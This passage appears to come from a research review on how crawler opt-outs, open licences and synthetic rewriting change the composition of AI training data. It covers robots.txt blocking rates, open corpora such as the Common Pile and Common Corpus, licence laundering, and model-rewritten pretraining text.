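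A second test by Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues weakens the contrast between reputable and misinformation sites. Some sites don't rely on robots.txt and instead refuse to send pages to visitors that identify themselves as AI crawlers. The researchers requested each homepage under an ordinary name and then under the names of Anthropic's crawlers. ClaudeBot was refused by 24.8 percent of reputable sites and 25.6 percent of misinformation sites. The older name "anthropic-ai" was refused by 18.0 and 10.2 percent, respectively. Misinformation sites are less open in practice than their robots.txt files suggest, perhaps because their hosting companies block bots for them.

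The news sites that block AI crawlers and those that allow them don't divide neatly by reputation either. Press Gazette's *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training* reports that 14 percent of the 50 biggest news sites allowed all 11 AI crawlers in the analysis. Fox News and GB News were among them, but so were Politico and the *Independent*. The 34 percent that blocked all 11 included the BBC and the *New York Times*, but also the *Daily Mail* and the *New York Post*.

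### What the blocks would do to a mix of news

The selection formula from the opening section can be used to calculate the dataset mix from these rates. Suppose half of a news corpus comes from outlets with a high factual rating and half from outlets with a low one, and the developer obeys every block on GPTBot.

| Outlets | Old share | Fraction still available | What remains of the old corpus | New share |
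|---|---|---|---|---|
| High factual rating | 50% | 44.6% | 22.3% | 31.7% |
| Low factual rating | 50% | 96.3% | 48.2% | 68.3% |
| Total | 100% | 70.5% | 70.5% | 100% |

Nobody trains on such a mix, but whatever the starting mix, the ratio of low-rated to high-rated text grows by a factor of 96.3/44.6, or about 2.2. If low-rated outlets supplied 10 percent of the news before the blocks, they would supply 19 percent afterwards.

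The calculation assumes that every outlet supplies the same amount of text. Large publishers write more and probably block more often, so the true shift within news is probably larger. The calculation also assumes that the developer doesn't filter for quality. A quality filter would remove much of the low-rated text even if its owners allow crawling.

### What happened in FineWeb and in Common Crawl's news archive

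Researchers can check this prediction by comparing different years of FineWeb, the larger English corpus that FineWeb-Edu is drawn from, because its makers filter each new Common Crawl release the same way. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the share of tokens from outlets with a high factual rating fell from 0.46 percent in the 2020 text to 0.26 percent in the 2025 text. Over the same years, the share from hyperpartisan right-wing sources rose from 19.3 to 24.8 percent, and the share from hyperpartisan left-wing sources from 18.9 to 22.4 percent.

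Those percentages must have different denominators. Otherwise, partisan sites would supply 47 percent of FineWeb's 2025 text and well-rated news outlets about a quarter of one percent. The hyperpartisan figures are more likely shares of a smaller pool, such as text from sites with a political rating, while the figures for well-rated outlets may be shares of all FineWeb text. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti do not state either denominator. Even 0.46 percent of all text looks low, because Longpre and colleagues estimated that news and periodicals supply 11 to 23 percent of the tokens in their three corpora.

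The paper reports the hyperpartisan increase in two other ways. On the Twitter scale, the share rises from 27.7 percent in 2020 to 31.0 percent in 2025, a relative increase of 12 percent. The closing discussion compares the periods before and after 2023, and reports increases of 54.6 percent for left-wing sites and 43.5 percent for right-wing sites, and a decrease of 11.3 percent for balanced sites. Those three changes are compatible only if partisan sites supplied about a fifth of the pool before 2023, well below the 27.7 percent given for 2020. Partisan text gains share in every version, but the relative gain could be anywhere from an eighth to a half.

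The fall in well-rated news is easier to test, because the relative change matters more than the level. Its share fell from 0.46 to 0.26 percent, a drop of about 43 percent. CCBot collects FineWeb's text, and Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that 48.3 percent of reputable sites blocked CCBot in May 2025. If the blocked sites supplied an average amount of text, losing them would cut the share of well-rated news by 43 to 48 percent, depending on how much the rest of the corpus shrank. The observed drop is at the bottom of that range. The match is partly luck, because the two papers use different lists of outlets and Common Crawl may have changed which pages it visits. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti decline to infer that the blocks caused the rise in partisan text.

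Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also looked for a loss of educational text and didn't find one. They had reason to expect a loss, because more than 20 percent of the FineWeb-Edu tokens they sampled from before 2024 came from sites that had closed those same pages to CCBot by August 2025. This share is well above the 8 percent that Fan and colleagues removed, probably because the sample came only from the million most visited sites, which block more often, and because the check took place seven months later. To test for a loss, they took 10,000 passages from each FineWeb release since 2015 and scored them from 0 to 5 with the classifier that had selected FineWeb-Edu. Passages scoring at least 3 made up 8.3 percent of the tokens on average before 2022, and 9.7 percent since.

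The test is crude because its later period starts more than a year before most of the blocks, which would hide a recent decline, and because the classifier scores how instructive a passage is, not whether it is true. The result is still evidence against the idea that opt-outs broadly deplete a web corpus of useful text, and it is consistent with the small change in topics that Fan and colleagues found.

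Common Crawl also runs a separate crawl of news sites. Lazzaroni, Lasser and Solovev (2026), in *Infini-News*, extracted 1.357 billion articles from it, covering August 2016 to April 2026. The monthly count peaked at 18.1 million in November 2022 and dropped noticeably from around mid-2023. They link the drop to publishers blocking CCBot, but don't claim to have shown a cause because they didn't check which sites had blocked it.

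The decline began in mid-2023, before most of the blocks, so something else must have contributed. In Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues' snapshots, 4.8 percent of reputable news sites blocked CCBot in September 2023 and 32.8 percent in January 2024. The crawl finds articles through publishers' news feeds and site maps, for example, so it loses an outlet that stops maintaining them. The archive also keeps every reprint, so losing one chain of papers that share articles can remove many copies of the same text. Comparing monthly article counts for blocking and non-blocking sites would show how much the blocks contributed.

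### Publishers that admit only their licensees

Some publishers generally block AI crawlers but allow those of a company that pays them. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the *Wall Street Journal*, the *New York Post*, the *Times* of London, *Bild*, the *Washington Post* and *Le Monde* allowed OpenAI's crawlers and blocked others. All six belong to publishers with OpenAI deals. Press Gazette, however, lists the *Journal* and the *Post* among sites that blocked every crawler it checked, so either their files changed between the two counts or one of the methods misread them.

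More recent evidence suggests that the *Journal* blocks AI crawlers selectively. In May 2026 its publisher, Dow Jones, began refusing every bot not on an approved list, according to *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots* (Deck, 2026). The list has more than 60 entries, mostly ordinary services such as search engines, but it includes three OpenAI crawlers. A Dow Jones executive told Deck that the change signals to others that they "must negotiate and partner directly with us". *The Atlantic* admits only bots that belong to a licensee or bring it substantial traffic. Reuters and *Time* had also switched to approved lists by June 2026, according to *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers* (Southern, 2026).

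Approved lists are still rare. Deck cites a count by Known Agents, a company that tracks bots, in which about 2 percent of 1,000 leading English-language publishers refuse all bots by default. An approved list shuts out every developer that has not reached an agreement, including developers that don't exist yet, whereas an ordinary block names particular crawlers and so misses new or obscure developers.

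How much of these publishers' text is available for training depends on who is building the model. OpenAI has access under its contracts, although Longpre and colleagues found that more sites block it than any other developer. A university that builds a model from Common Crawl has no contract and loses the text when the publisher blocks CCBot. Being on the list doesn't prove that OpenAI may train on the articles, because the company uses separate crawlers for training, search and fetching pages users ask about.

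### Opt-outs that platforms set

Dow Jones clearly chose its own policy, but for most sites that opt out, it is much harder to tell who chose. For *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda (2026) collected robots.txt and similar files in October 2026 from 3,445,751 working sites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany, then compared them with the templates that hosting companies and website builders write for their customers.

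Few sites opted out, from 0.70 percent in Germany to 3.82 percent in the Czech Republic. Platform and hosting defaults accounted for 15 to 20 percent of opt-outs in Poland, Hungary and Germany, 71 percent in Slovakia and 78 percent in the Czech Republic. Nearly all the Czech and Slovak defaults come from one company, Shoptet, whose software runs online shops. In August or early September 2026, Shoptet added a line to its customers' robots.txt files that allows search engines and refuses AI training. Without that line, the Czech opt-out rate would be 0.84 percent.

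About 60 percent of Czech Shoptet sites refuse AI crawlers, though shop owners can change the setting. At IdoSell, a Polish shop platform that blocks AI crawlers unless the merchant objects, the figure is 95.2 percent. Almost no owners refuse when they have to switch the refusal on themselves. Cloudflare, which delivers pages for millions of sites, offers a ready-made robots.txt that refuses AI training, but at most 2.1 percent of its sites in any of the five countries use it. At the website builder Squarespace, the figure is 0.19 percent.

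These numbers are weak evidence of what site owners want. A Czech shopkeeper who has never opened the settings page officially refuses or permits AI training depending on the platform's default. Lawenda estimates that owners wrote their own opt-outs on well under half a percent of sites, even in the country with the highest rate.

The right to opt out belongs to the copyright owner, and courts haven't settled whether a platform can use it for its customers. In December 2025 an appeals court in Hamburg treated a picture agency's published opt-out as the photographer's own, because the agency held a licence from him. The case then went to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which had not ruled by October 2026. Nobody has tested whether a company that only hosts a shop can opt out for its customers in the same way. If courts decide that it can't, developers could lawfully ignore most Czech opt-outs.

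Some news publishers appear to have opted out deliberately. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that 26 reputable sites changed their rules for the search company Perplexity's crawler from partial access to none in July 2024, a month after reports that the crawler was ignoring robots.txt. Lawenda also found that popular sites opted out 3.6 to 13 times as often as other sites.

Sites that block AI crawlers may object to training but accept some other uses of their content by AI. *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (2026) follows 22,000 sites that block one or more AI crawlers. When Google began letting sites withdraw from AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, almost none of these sites withdrew in the first week, even though they had the clearest record of refusing AI. A likely reason is that a summary brings a site some visitors, whereas training brings it little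 or nothing. One week is a short test, however.

Lawenda's work also shows that the usual lists of websites miss many opt-outs, because lists from Common Crawl leave out sites that block its crawler. To measure the error, Lawenda drew 10,000 domains at random from the official register of Slovak addresses. In that sample, 4.3 percent of working sites opted out, compared with 2.9 percent on the Common Crawl list, so the list missed about a third of the opt-outs. Slovakia is the only one of the five countries that publishes its register, and the error elsewhere is unknown.

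### What still reaches a model

A blocking rate describes the policies sites publish, and a small choice in counting can change the rate. AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index (Nov 25, 2026)* (2026) first reported that 25.2 percent of the most popular sites with a readable policy blocked GPTBot, then cut the figure to 16.8 percent four days later. The difference came from 715 sites whose servers had refused requests for robots.txt. AnswerIndex had counted these sites as blocking every crawler, but the internet standard for robots.txt lets a crawler treat a refused file as no restriction.

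Crawlers also differ in how closely they obey robots.txt. Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, tested this at their university, where they could see every visit to 36 websites over 40 days. On one busy site they posted three versions of robots.txt, each stricter than the last, for two weeks each. The 130 bots that identified themselves complied less as the rules got stricter, and some kinds, including AI search crawlers, rarely checked the file. Some of the apparent violations came from bots posing as well-known crawlers.

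The crawlers that matter most for pretraining are more compliant. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite tests in which those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed robots.txt. But a company that obeys robots.txt may still obtain text from a site that blocks its training crawler. If a user asks its chatbot about an article, the company may fetch the page under a different crawler name, which the site may not have blocked. The text then becomes part of a conversation that the company might later use for training.

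Old copies are a larger gap. If a newspaper blocked CCBot in late 2023, the pages the crawler had already collected are still in the Common Crawl archive. Fan and colleagues and OpenEuroLLM went back and deleted such pages, but most developers never do.

Fan and colleagues also measured how much text remains after such deletions. They searched for runs of 50 tokens that matched text on the *New York Times* website. These appeared in 0.354 percent of documents before the deletions and 0.267 percent after, so about three quarters of the matches remained. Many of the remaining matches were in *Times* articles that other sites had republished.

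A developer can also correct the mix by measuring which kinds of site refuse crawlers and adjusting the sampling to compensate, as Bouchaud and Ramaciotti suggest. In the news example, showing the model each remaining high-rated article about 2.2 times as often as each low-rated one would restore the even split, as would discarding more than half of the low-rated text. But if the well-rated outlets keep blocking crawlers, a developer without a licence will have their reporting up to about 2023 and mostly reprints after that.

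## What is left when only openly licensed material is used

The strictest rule a developer can adopt is to train only on public-domain and openly licensed works. This rule excludes every work without a recognised permission, whereas site blocks remove only a modest share of a web corpus.

Most open licences for text and images come from Creative Commons. With CC0, the creator gives up all rights. CC BY requires credit, and CC BY-SA also requires anyone who adapts the work to release the result under the same terms, a condition called ShareAlike. Versions marked NC forbid commercial use, and those marked ND forbid adaptations. Under the Open Definition, a standard from the Open Knowledge Foundation, NC and ND licences are not open.

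### How many web images are clearly free to use

Shcherbakov, Dalaud and Peukert (2025), in *AI needs better data than the law allows*, found that fewer than 0.01 percent of the images in LAION-5B, a public set of captioned web images, were clearly licensed for unrestricted use. The project covered about two billion images (Peukert, Dalaud and Shcherbakov, 2024, *Licensing, Copyright and AI Training Data*), so at most about 200,000 would remain if only those were used.

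The study also compared images of known legal status with the full set. Filtering by licence introduced what the researchers call "severe bias". Cooper, Peukert and colleagues report that images with a stated licence and images whose owners have opted out differ in the concepts they depict and in pixel count. An opt-out rule distorted the set less than a rule requiring advance permission.

Arithmetic explains much of that difference. If owners withdraw a fraction r of a dataset, no category's share can change by more than r. With 10 percent of the images gone, the share of photographs of people could change by at most 10 percentage points, and only if the withdrawn images were all photographs of people or included none. The licence filter removes more than 99.99 percent of the dataset, so the mix can change almost without limit.

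The size of r depends on what counts as a refusal. Lee and Hong (2025), in *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, looked for several kinds of refusal in CommonPool, a web collection of 12.8 billion captioned images. At least 122 million samples, about 1 percent, carried some sign of a copyright notice, and between 9 and 13 percent had a watermark. Of the samples from the 50 largest domains, 60 percent came from sites whose terms prohibit scraping. A developer that honoured only copyright notices would keep nearly everything, while one that obeyed every site's terms could lose most of the images from those domains. The finding that opt-outs distort less is therefore most reliable where owners use a narrow, machine-readable signal.

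"Bias" here means difference from LAION-5B, which is itself a skewed sample of the world's pictures, so a licensed subset could differ sharply from it and still represent some people or places better. The comparison does show how much a licence filter would change the data developers now use. Shcherbakov and colleagues see a conflict with the EU's AI Act, which requires representative training data. But that requirement covers only systems the act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants, so it wouldn't apply to most image generators.

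### Image sets built from museums and volunteers

A developer can find many more free images by going to institutions that publish the legal status of their collections. *Public Domain 12M* (Meyer, Padgett and colleagues, 2024) describes a set of 12.4 million images gathered this way, all labelled as public domain or CC0. That is about 60 times the most that the licence filter would leave in LAION's two billion. The LAION figure understates how much free material exists, because very few images on ordinary web pages have a clear licence that a filter can recognise.

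Spawning, the company behind the dataset, started with about 38 million images. Galleries, libraries, archives and museums supplied 23.1 million, Wikimedia Commons 11.3 million and iNaturalist, where volunteers post photographs of plants and animals, 3.2 million. Almost a quarter of the images were scans of pages containing only text. Spawning removed these, along with small images and duplicates. It then scored the rest with a model trained on people's judgements of beauty and dropped the bottom half.

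Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting dataset over-represents Western countries and older works, and warn that this makes it less useful for contemporary subjects. The volunteers' photographs make it somewhat more recent, but not necessarily less Western. The beauty filter, which copyright did not require, probably changed the mix as well, since a rating model trained on one group's taste can favour some kinds of picture over others. The team chose 12.4 million images to match the size of an existing research dataset, and about 25 million more public-domain images remained on its platform, Source.Plus.

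The pictures came with catalogue entries of uneven quality, so Meyer and colleagues had another AI model write new captions. If that model had learned a living artist's style from its own training data, it might name the artist when describing an old painting, and the image generator would then learn to imitate the artist without being trained on the artist's work. Meyer and colleagues therefore checked the captions against a list of artists and deleted the names of any who were still alive after 1954.

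*CommonCanvas* (Gokaslan, 2024) describes a larger alternative, CommonCatalog, which has about 70 million Creative Commons images and also uses machine-written captions. It is larger partly because it accepts licences that require credit or ShareAlike terms. Meyer and colleagues avoided these licences because nobody has settled how an image generator could credit millions of photographers, or whether its pictures must carry the same licence as its training data.

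### What the open text corpora contain

In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) assembled about eight terabytes of text from 30 sources. They accepted public-domain works and works under any licence that meets the Open Definition. Each source is free to use for a particular reason, and those reasons largely determine what kind of writing the corpus contains.

| Kind of text | Main sources | Why developers may use it |
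|---|---|---|
| Research | Medical articles, preprints, other scientific papers | Open-access rules; authors' choice of licence |
| Government | US federal documents and regulations, British parliamentary debates | US law gives federal employees' writing no copyright; Britain uses an open licence |
| Patents | US patents and published applications | Public domain |
| Law | US court decisions | Public domain |
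| Books | Pre-1929 books from libraries, Project Gutenberg | Expired copyright |
| Teaching and reference | Open textbooks, Wikipedia and other wikis | Creative Commons licences |
| Computer code | Programs in 15 languages and formats after filtering | Free-software licences |
| Discussion | Stack Exchange, GitHub comments, Ubuntu chat logs | Site terms, project licences or public domain |
| Speech | Transcripts of 1.1 million YouTube videos | Uploaders' choice of licence |
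| Web pages | Pages in Common Crawl, recipes, a few news sites | Creative Commons licences |

The size of a source in this corpus is a poor guide to how much a model will train on it. Patents are the second-largest source, and their repetitive legal wording is unlike most other English. Kandpal and colleagues therefore trained a small model on each large source, reduced the share of sources that produced weak models and repeated the better ones. They set a limit of about six repetitions in a training run of a trillion tokens. When they doubled the length of the run without changing the mixture, the model trained on some sources up to 16 times, because the better open text runs out long before the rest.

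*Common Corpus* (2025) describes a collection of nearly the same size with a different balance. Its four largest parts hold about 1.86 trillion tokens.

| Part of Common Corpus | Documents | Tokens | Share of the four parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culture, mostly old books and newspapers | 93 million | 886 billion | 47.7% |
| Government | 76 million | 407 billion | 21.9% |
| Code | 203 million | 283 billion | 15.2% |
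| Science | 19 million | 281 billion | 15.1% |

Public-domain works supply 1.14 trillion tokens, more than half of Common Corpus. Common Corpus covers more languages than the Common Pile, and so has much less English. The Common Pile focuses on English, and its builders used a language classifier to remove text in other languages from the version they trained their models on.

The definition of "open" can change a corpus as much as the choice of sources. KL3M, another legally cautious corpus, doesn't accept the CC BY-SA license, so it excludes Wikipedia and Stack Exchange. According to Kandpal and colleagues, it consists almost entirely of government documents. At three terabytes, it is less than half the size of the Common Pile.

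### Writing and speakers that are thin or missing

Both corpora have plenty of very old writing and certain kinds of recent writing, but their coverage of the decades between is patchy. In the United States, copyright in books from the 1920s lasts 95 years from publication, so the public domain advances by one year each January. The wikis, programming forums and chat logs date from this century. In the Common Pile, much of the writing from the years between comes from judges, members of parliament, civil servants and patent lawyers, because their work was free to use from the start or their institutions released it. The court decisions span 365 years. Very little commercial fiction or journalism from those middle decades is available.

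Everyday writing is scarce for all periods. Kandpal and colleagues acknowledge that the Common Pile has little from personal blogs, tutorials, hobbies and sports, and suggest this is one reason their models did worse on some tests of common sense. Most bloggers never attach a licence to their posts, so this rule excludes them.

The YouTube transcripts are the main source of ordinary speech. Kandpal and colleagues picked more than 2,000 channels by hand and transcribed over 470,000 hours of video. At 150 words a minute, that would be about four billion words, or roughly a third of one percent of the raw corpus. The speakers are people who run a channel and chose an open licence for it, so they are hardly a cross-section of English speakers.

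Smaller languages have the same gaps and less openly licensed text to fill them. *Dynaword* (Enevoldsen, Jensen and colleagues, 2025) presents the largest openly licensed Danish corpus, with 4.8 billion tokens. FineWeb's Danish text, collected from the web without clearance, has about 26 billion. To meet the licence rule, the team left out 32 million tokens of tweets and 100 million of crawled web pages that an earlier Danish corpus had included. The resulting corpus has a disproportionate amount of legal text and little social media.

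Licence terms can also confine a system to one language. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (2026), da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues, a team based in Brazil, built small models that flag harmful prompts, such as requests for help with violence. They trained the version meant for commercial use only on data whose licences allow that. Their two Brazilian-Portuguese collections of abusive social media comments had noncommercial terms, so the team set them aside for later work and trained and tested the classifier entirely in English.

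The licences were not the only cause of the loss of Portuguese, since the team also trained a research version on other noncommercial data and could have tried the Portuguese sets there. The case also shows a weakness in how developers measure what a model loses to clearance. Every test prompt was in English, so the tests couldn't measure the loss of Portuguese. Adding the noncommercial data barely changed the overall scores on these tests, and the paper calls the licence limit "nearly free".

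### Scanning errors in old print

Old books and newspapers enter a corpus as page scans, which software converts to text using optical character recognition. Faded ink, narrow columns and old typefaces cause mistakes, and a bad scan can turn a paragraph into stray letters and punctuation. These errors are concentrated in the public-domain material that open corpora depend on most.

Enevoldsen and colleagues considered adding the Danish part of Common Corpus, about 0.3 billion tokens, to their own corpus. They checked what share of the characters were letters, which is high in clean prose, and found that it was generally below 70 percent. Most of the text was unreadable, so they rejected all of it. Danish would still have appeared in a count of Common Corpus tokens by language, even though a model could have learned almost no Danish from that text.

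Kandpal and colleagues used a word-frequency filter to remove badly scanned text. It gives each word a probability based on how often the word appears in a large reference collection, and combines these into a score for the document. Misread words are rare or absent in that collection, so a badly scanned page scores very low and the filter drops it. Unusual but genuine words also lower the score, so dialect writing and early spelling run a higher risk of removal than standard modern prose. Kandpal and colleagues set the filter to catch only extreme cases, but they did not measure this effect.

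A bad scan can be repaired without anyone's permission, unlike a missing licence. Enevoldsen and colleagues think recent text-recognition software could improve many of the documents in Common Corpus. They accepted other scanned books after an extra quality check, so old print can be usable. Libraries would still have to run their collections through the new software, and books in languages with few readers may be processed last.

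### Levendowski's argument and the reply

In *How Copyright Law Can Fix Artificial Intelligence's Implicit Bias Problem* (2018), the legal scholar Amanda Levendowski argued that copyright steers developers towards data that is legally safe but unrepresentative. Large companies can use their own users' data or pay for licences. Other developers look for data that nobody is likely to sue over, which she called "biased, low-friction data". Her examples included public-domain books, Wikipedia, and the emails of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in a fraud scandal. Researchers used the emails for years because regulators had published them and they were easy to get, although they show only how one company's employees wrote to one another around 2000.

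Levendowski added that copyright makes it riskier for outsiders to copy a system's data to look for bias. As a remedy, she proposed that courts treat training on protected works as fair use, so that developers could choose data for its quality and range and critics could check their choices.

The open corpora support her account of legally safe data. They rely on the same kinds of source, and they contain far more writing by officials, scientists and programmers than by other people. Her account of how developers behave has held up less well. Many developers, including small ones, trained on Common Crawl instead of limiting themselves to safe data, and relied on copyright exceptions or on the chance that nobody would sue. Her argument now applies mainly to developers who accept strict clearance, and would apply to many more if courts or legislatures required such clearance.

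Uncleared web data is arguably no better. According to Cooper and colleagues, existing data is mostly in English, under-represents the Global South and contains persistent cultural and gender biases. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) reviews audits of the LAION sets that found hateful content, stereotypes and racial slurs. One researcher also identified thousands of images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, which led its makers to withdraw it in December 2023. Carefully sourced open data does better on harmful content. Spawning's filters and manual checks for nudity and ethnic slurs flagged fewer than 0.05 percent of its 38 million images.

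The reply shows that free access doesn't produce balanced data by itself, but it doesn't refute Levendowski's main point. A developer with access to the whole web can measure its skew and correct it, for example by seeking out Portuguese text or sampling blogs more heavily. A developer limited to open data may have no such text to sample. Cooper and colleagues similarly argue that exclusive licences give only the companies that can pay the chance to rebalance their data.

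No one has measured whether open data is more or less representative than the web overall, because the audits compare each dataset with the web or assess it on its own. A better test would compare both open data and the web with an outside standard, such as the number of speakers of each language or where people live. The results would probably vary by trait, with open corpora scoring well on science and poorly on casual speech. A single score could not be used to decide which trait matters more.

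### Why licence labels mislead

Every figure about open data depends on licence labels, and an audit cited by Cooper and colleagues found that about 65 percent of the datasets in public AI repositories had missing, incorrect or ambiguous licence information. People also sometimes misread accurate labels. FineWeb's open licence, for example, covers the collection as a whole but gives no rights in the individual web pages, which still belong to whoever wrote them.

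A more serious problem is licence laundering, in which someone who doesn't own a work uploads it with a permissive label and later users trust the label. The Common Pile leaves out YouTube Commons and the research index OpenAlex because its builders weren't confident that the owners had supplied the licences. Common Corpus uses OpenAlex data, and some of its sources lack full licence records for each document. Careful builders also make mistakes. Enevoldsen and colleagues note that the first release of an earlier Danish corpus included film subtitles that turned out to be under copyright.

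*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced 232,270 chains, each running from a dataset to a model trained on it and then to an application that uses the model, to measure what happens to licence labels as data moves between projects. The datasets and models came from Hugging Face, where developers share them, and the applications came from the code-hosting site GitHub. In 62.3 percent of the chains, the dataset, the model or the application had no declared licence.

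Material with no licence often acquired one as it was reused. When a dataset had no licence, the model trained on it had one in 88.8 percent of cases. The best-known example is Books3, a set of 196,640 books taken from a pirate library and circulated under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. A Danish anti-piracy group forced its withdrawal in 2023.

Jewitt and colleagues found that declared licence terms were lost too. Of the 87,639 chains in which all three items had a licence, 37.5 percent lost at least one type of licence term. Permissive terms, which place few conditions on the user, survived from dataset to application 95.1 percent of the time. ShareAlike terms survived in 739 of 15,678 chains, or 4.7 percent. The terms of Wikipedia's dataset survived to the end in 86 of the 4,849 chains that began with it.

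These percentages describe labels, and a lost label doesn't always mean that someone broke the licence. Courts haven't decided whether a model trained on ShareAlike text counts as an adaptation of it. If it doesn't, the model's makers may be free to choose another licence. An application's label may also cover only the application's own code, which its author can license freely. Missing licences are therefore the strongest evidence of a real problem, because nobody downstream can grant rights that the owner never gave.

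A few famous datasets also weigh heavily in the 62.3 percent figure. Among datasets with no licence, the top tenth accounted for 89.5 percent of the cases in which a model then acquired a licence. ImageNet-1K, a standard collection for training image recognition, reaches 1,709 applications by itself. This concentration suggests that settling the licensing status of a few dozen datasets would clear up much of the uncertainty in the chains that can be traced. Only 7.1 percent of models on Hugging Face declare their training data, so the study can't show whether the others do better or worse.

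A public domain label may be correct only in some countries. A novel published in 1925 by an author who died in 1960 is free to use in the United States, but most European countries protect it until the end of 2030, 70 years after the author's death. Enevoldsen and colleagues therefore ask for a licence that others can trace, with the evidence recorded beside the claim. For *Alice in Wonderland*, the evidence would be the author's death in 1898.

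Licence labels are hard to check for millions of items. Weinberg (2024), in *Clearing Rights For A 'Non-Infringing' Collection Of AI Training Media Is Hard*, asks whether Source.Plus can rely on Wikimedia's CC0 labels for tens of millions of images. He also asks whether a developer who trusted a wrong label in good faith would be any less liable. If good faith is no defence, even an open corpus carries some legal risk, and the developer has a reason to use fewer, better-documented sources.

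Kandpal and colleagues searched the web pages in 52 releases of Common Crawl for Creative Commons marks, but many hits were false. For example, a page might credit one free photograph but be otherwise fully protected. They checked the 1,000 domains with the most text by hand and kept only those where the licence covered everything. A blogger's small site with a valid licence would have been left out, because nobody had time to check it. Checking a random sample of the smaller domains would show how much openly licensed writing by individuals is lost this way.

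## Synthetic, commissioned, bought and in-house data as substitutes

AI developers who can't clear a work have substitutes, and Judge Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California named some in his *Order on Fair Use* (2025) in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. He wrote that Anthropic could have trained its models without the plaintiffs' books, or any books, by spending more on staff writers to produce good examples, engineers to improve bad ones, and electricity for extra rounds of training.

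Developers now use many of these substitutes. AI models do the rewriting that Judge Alsup described engineers doing, and staffing companies supply the writers. Anthropic bought books, and companies that run large online platforms can also train on what their users post.

Musicians who replay part of a song instead of sampling it, known as interpolation, avoid the copyright in the recording, which covers only the actual sounds. A text has only one copyright, and no similar rule lets anyone closely imitate its wording. Anyone may use the facts, ideas and methods in a text, but a substitute needs no permission only if it takes nothing else.

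### Rewriting web pages with a model

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) distinguishes two ways of making synthetic pretraining text. A developer can have a model rewrite existing web pages or write something like a textbook from scratch. Rewriting is already common. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) cites one corpus with two trillion rewritten tokens. *BeyondWeb* (2025) describes a rewriting method that helped to produce the seven-trillion-token corpus for Arcee AI's AFM-4.5B model.

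Niklaus and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI company Hugging Face, published their own pipeline, FinePhrase, with its code, prompts and output. It uses SmolLM2, a small open model with 1.7 billion weights, to rewrite pages from FineWeb, the filtered Common Crawl corpus. The model is prompted to turn a page into a maths problem with a worked solution, a list of frequently asked questions, a table with a question about it, or a step-by-step tutorial.

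The pipeline ran on 100 graphics processors and produced 1.35 billion texts (486 billion tokens). It took about 14,700 processor-hours, which would cost about $44,000 at an assumed rental price of $3 each. An earlier project, REWIRE, used a much larger model and needed about 352,000 processor-hours to produce 400 billion tokens.

The last step is mixing the rewritten text with original web pages. In most of their tests, Niklaus and colleagues used equal amounts of each and took the original half from FineWeb pages that a classifier had rated highly for educational value. They trained small models on 21 billion tokens and averaged their scores on 12 benchmarks. In an early round, models trained only on tutorials scored 12.32, and adding original pages raised this to 14.30. DCLM, the best ordinary web corpus they tested, scored 13.77. Adding original text improved scores for all four formats,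 though the gain was negligible for maths problems.

Rewriting can also recover pages that a quality filter would discard. Replacing half of the highly rated text with rewritten versions of the lowest-rated pages raised the average from 11.82 to 12.99. But the rewritten formats did worse than DCLM on tests of common sense, which Niklaus and colleagues attribute to less varied language. Some generators are especially repetitive. When the team asked Qwen 3 for maths problems, 7,619 of 10,000 outputs began with the same word.

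FinePhrase still depends on other people's writing throughout. The source pages and the original pages in the mix belong to millions of site owners, and nobody asked them for permission. SmolLM2 also learned to write from existing text. Other pipelines stay even closer to their sources. *RePro* (2025) trains its rewriter with rewards for preserving the original's meaning, structure and length. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) likewise describes rewriting as keeping the meaning while polishing the surface.

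A rewrite can avoid the author's exact wording, as an interpolation avoids the original recording, and a model that isn't trained on the original page is less likely to repeat it. That could help a developer in Germany, where the Munich ruling was based on lyrics that a model had memorised. However, the developer still has to copy the page before rewriting it, and a rewritten short story that keeps the plot and characters might itself infringe. A table of rainfall figures taken from a weather report probably wouldn't. A producer who interpolates a song clears the composition, but FinePhrase's makers cleared none of the pages, so the dataset's lawfulness depends on the same exceptions as training on the original text.

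A developer that uses a commercial model to rewrite text is also bound by the model owner's terms. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that the terms of most commercial models forbid customers from using the output to train a competing model. A developer can avoid this restriction by choosing an open model, as Hugging Face did.

A developer could make the whole chain permissible by rewriting only openly licensed text with a generator trained only on such text. MixtureVitae, a mostly permissively licensed mix with much instruction-like text, is a partial example. But rewriting the Common Pile would produce more text about patents, court cases and science, and very little from bloggers. Training on four versions of a page is an alternative to repeating the same page four times, but it doesn't add text by new authors.

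### Whose writing survives the rewrite

*Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law* (Cofone, Strandburg and Tilmes, 2026) points out that data made by transforming a collected sample inherits the sample's gaps and is usually further from reality than the sample. Its examples mostly concern privacy, such as adding random noise to patients' records, but the argument also applies to rewritten web pages, because a newspaper's articles can't be rewritten if they never enter the corpus.

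Rewriting also changes which kinds of writing a corpus contains. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes ELMOD, a German language model whose builders rewrote 83.93 billion tokens of web text that had scored poorly for educational value. They used Qwen3-8B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to rewrite each passage as an expert textbook, a children's textbook or a blog post, chosen at random. The result was 73.33 billion tokens long, and the builders think the process probably dropped repetitive, colloquial and non-educational content. In their tests, models trained only on the rewritten text did as well as models trained on pages that were better to begin with. Test scores can improve even as the corpus loses the informal German that many people write to one another.

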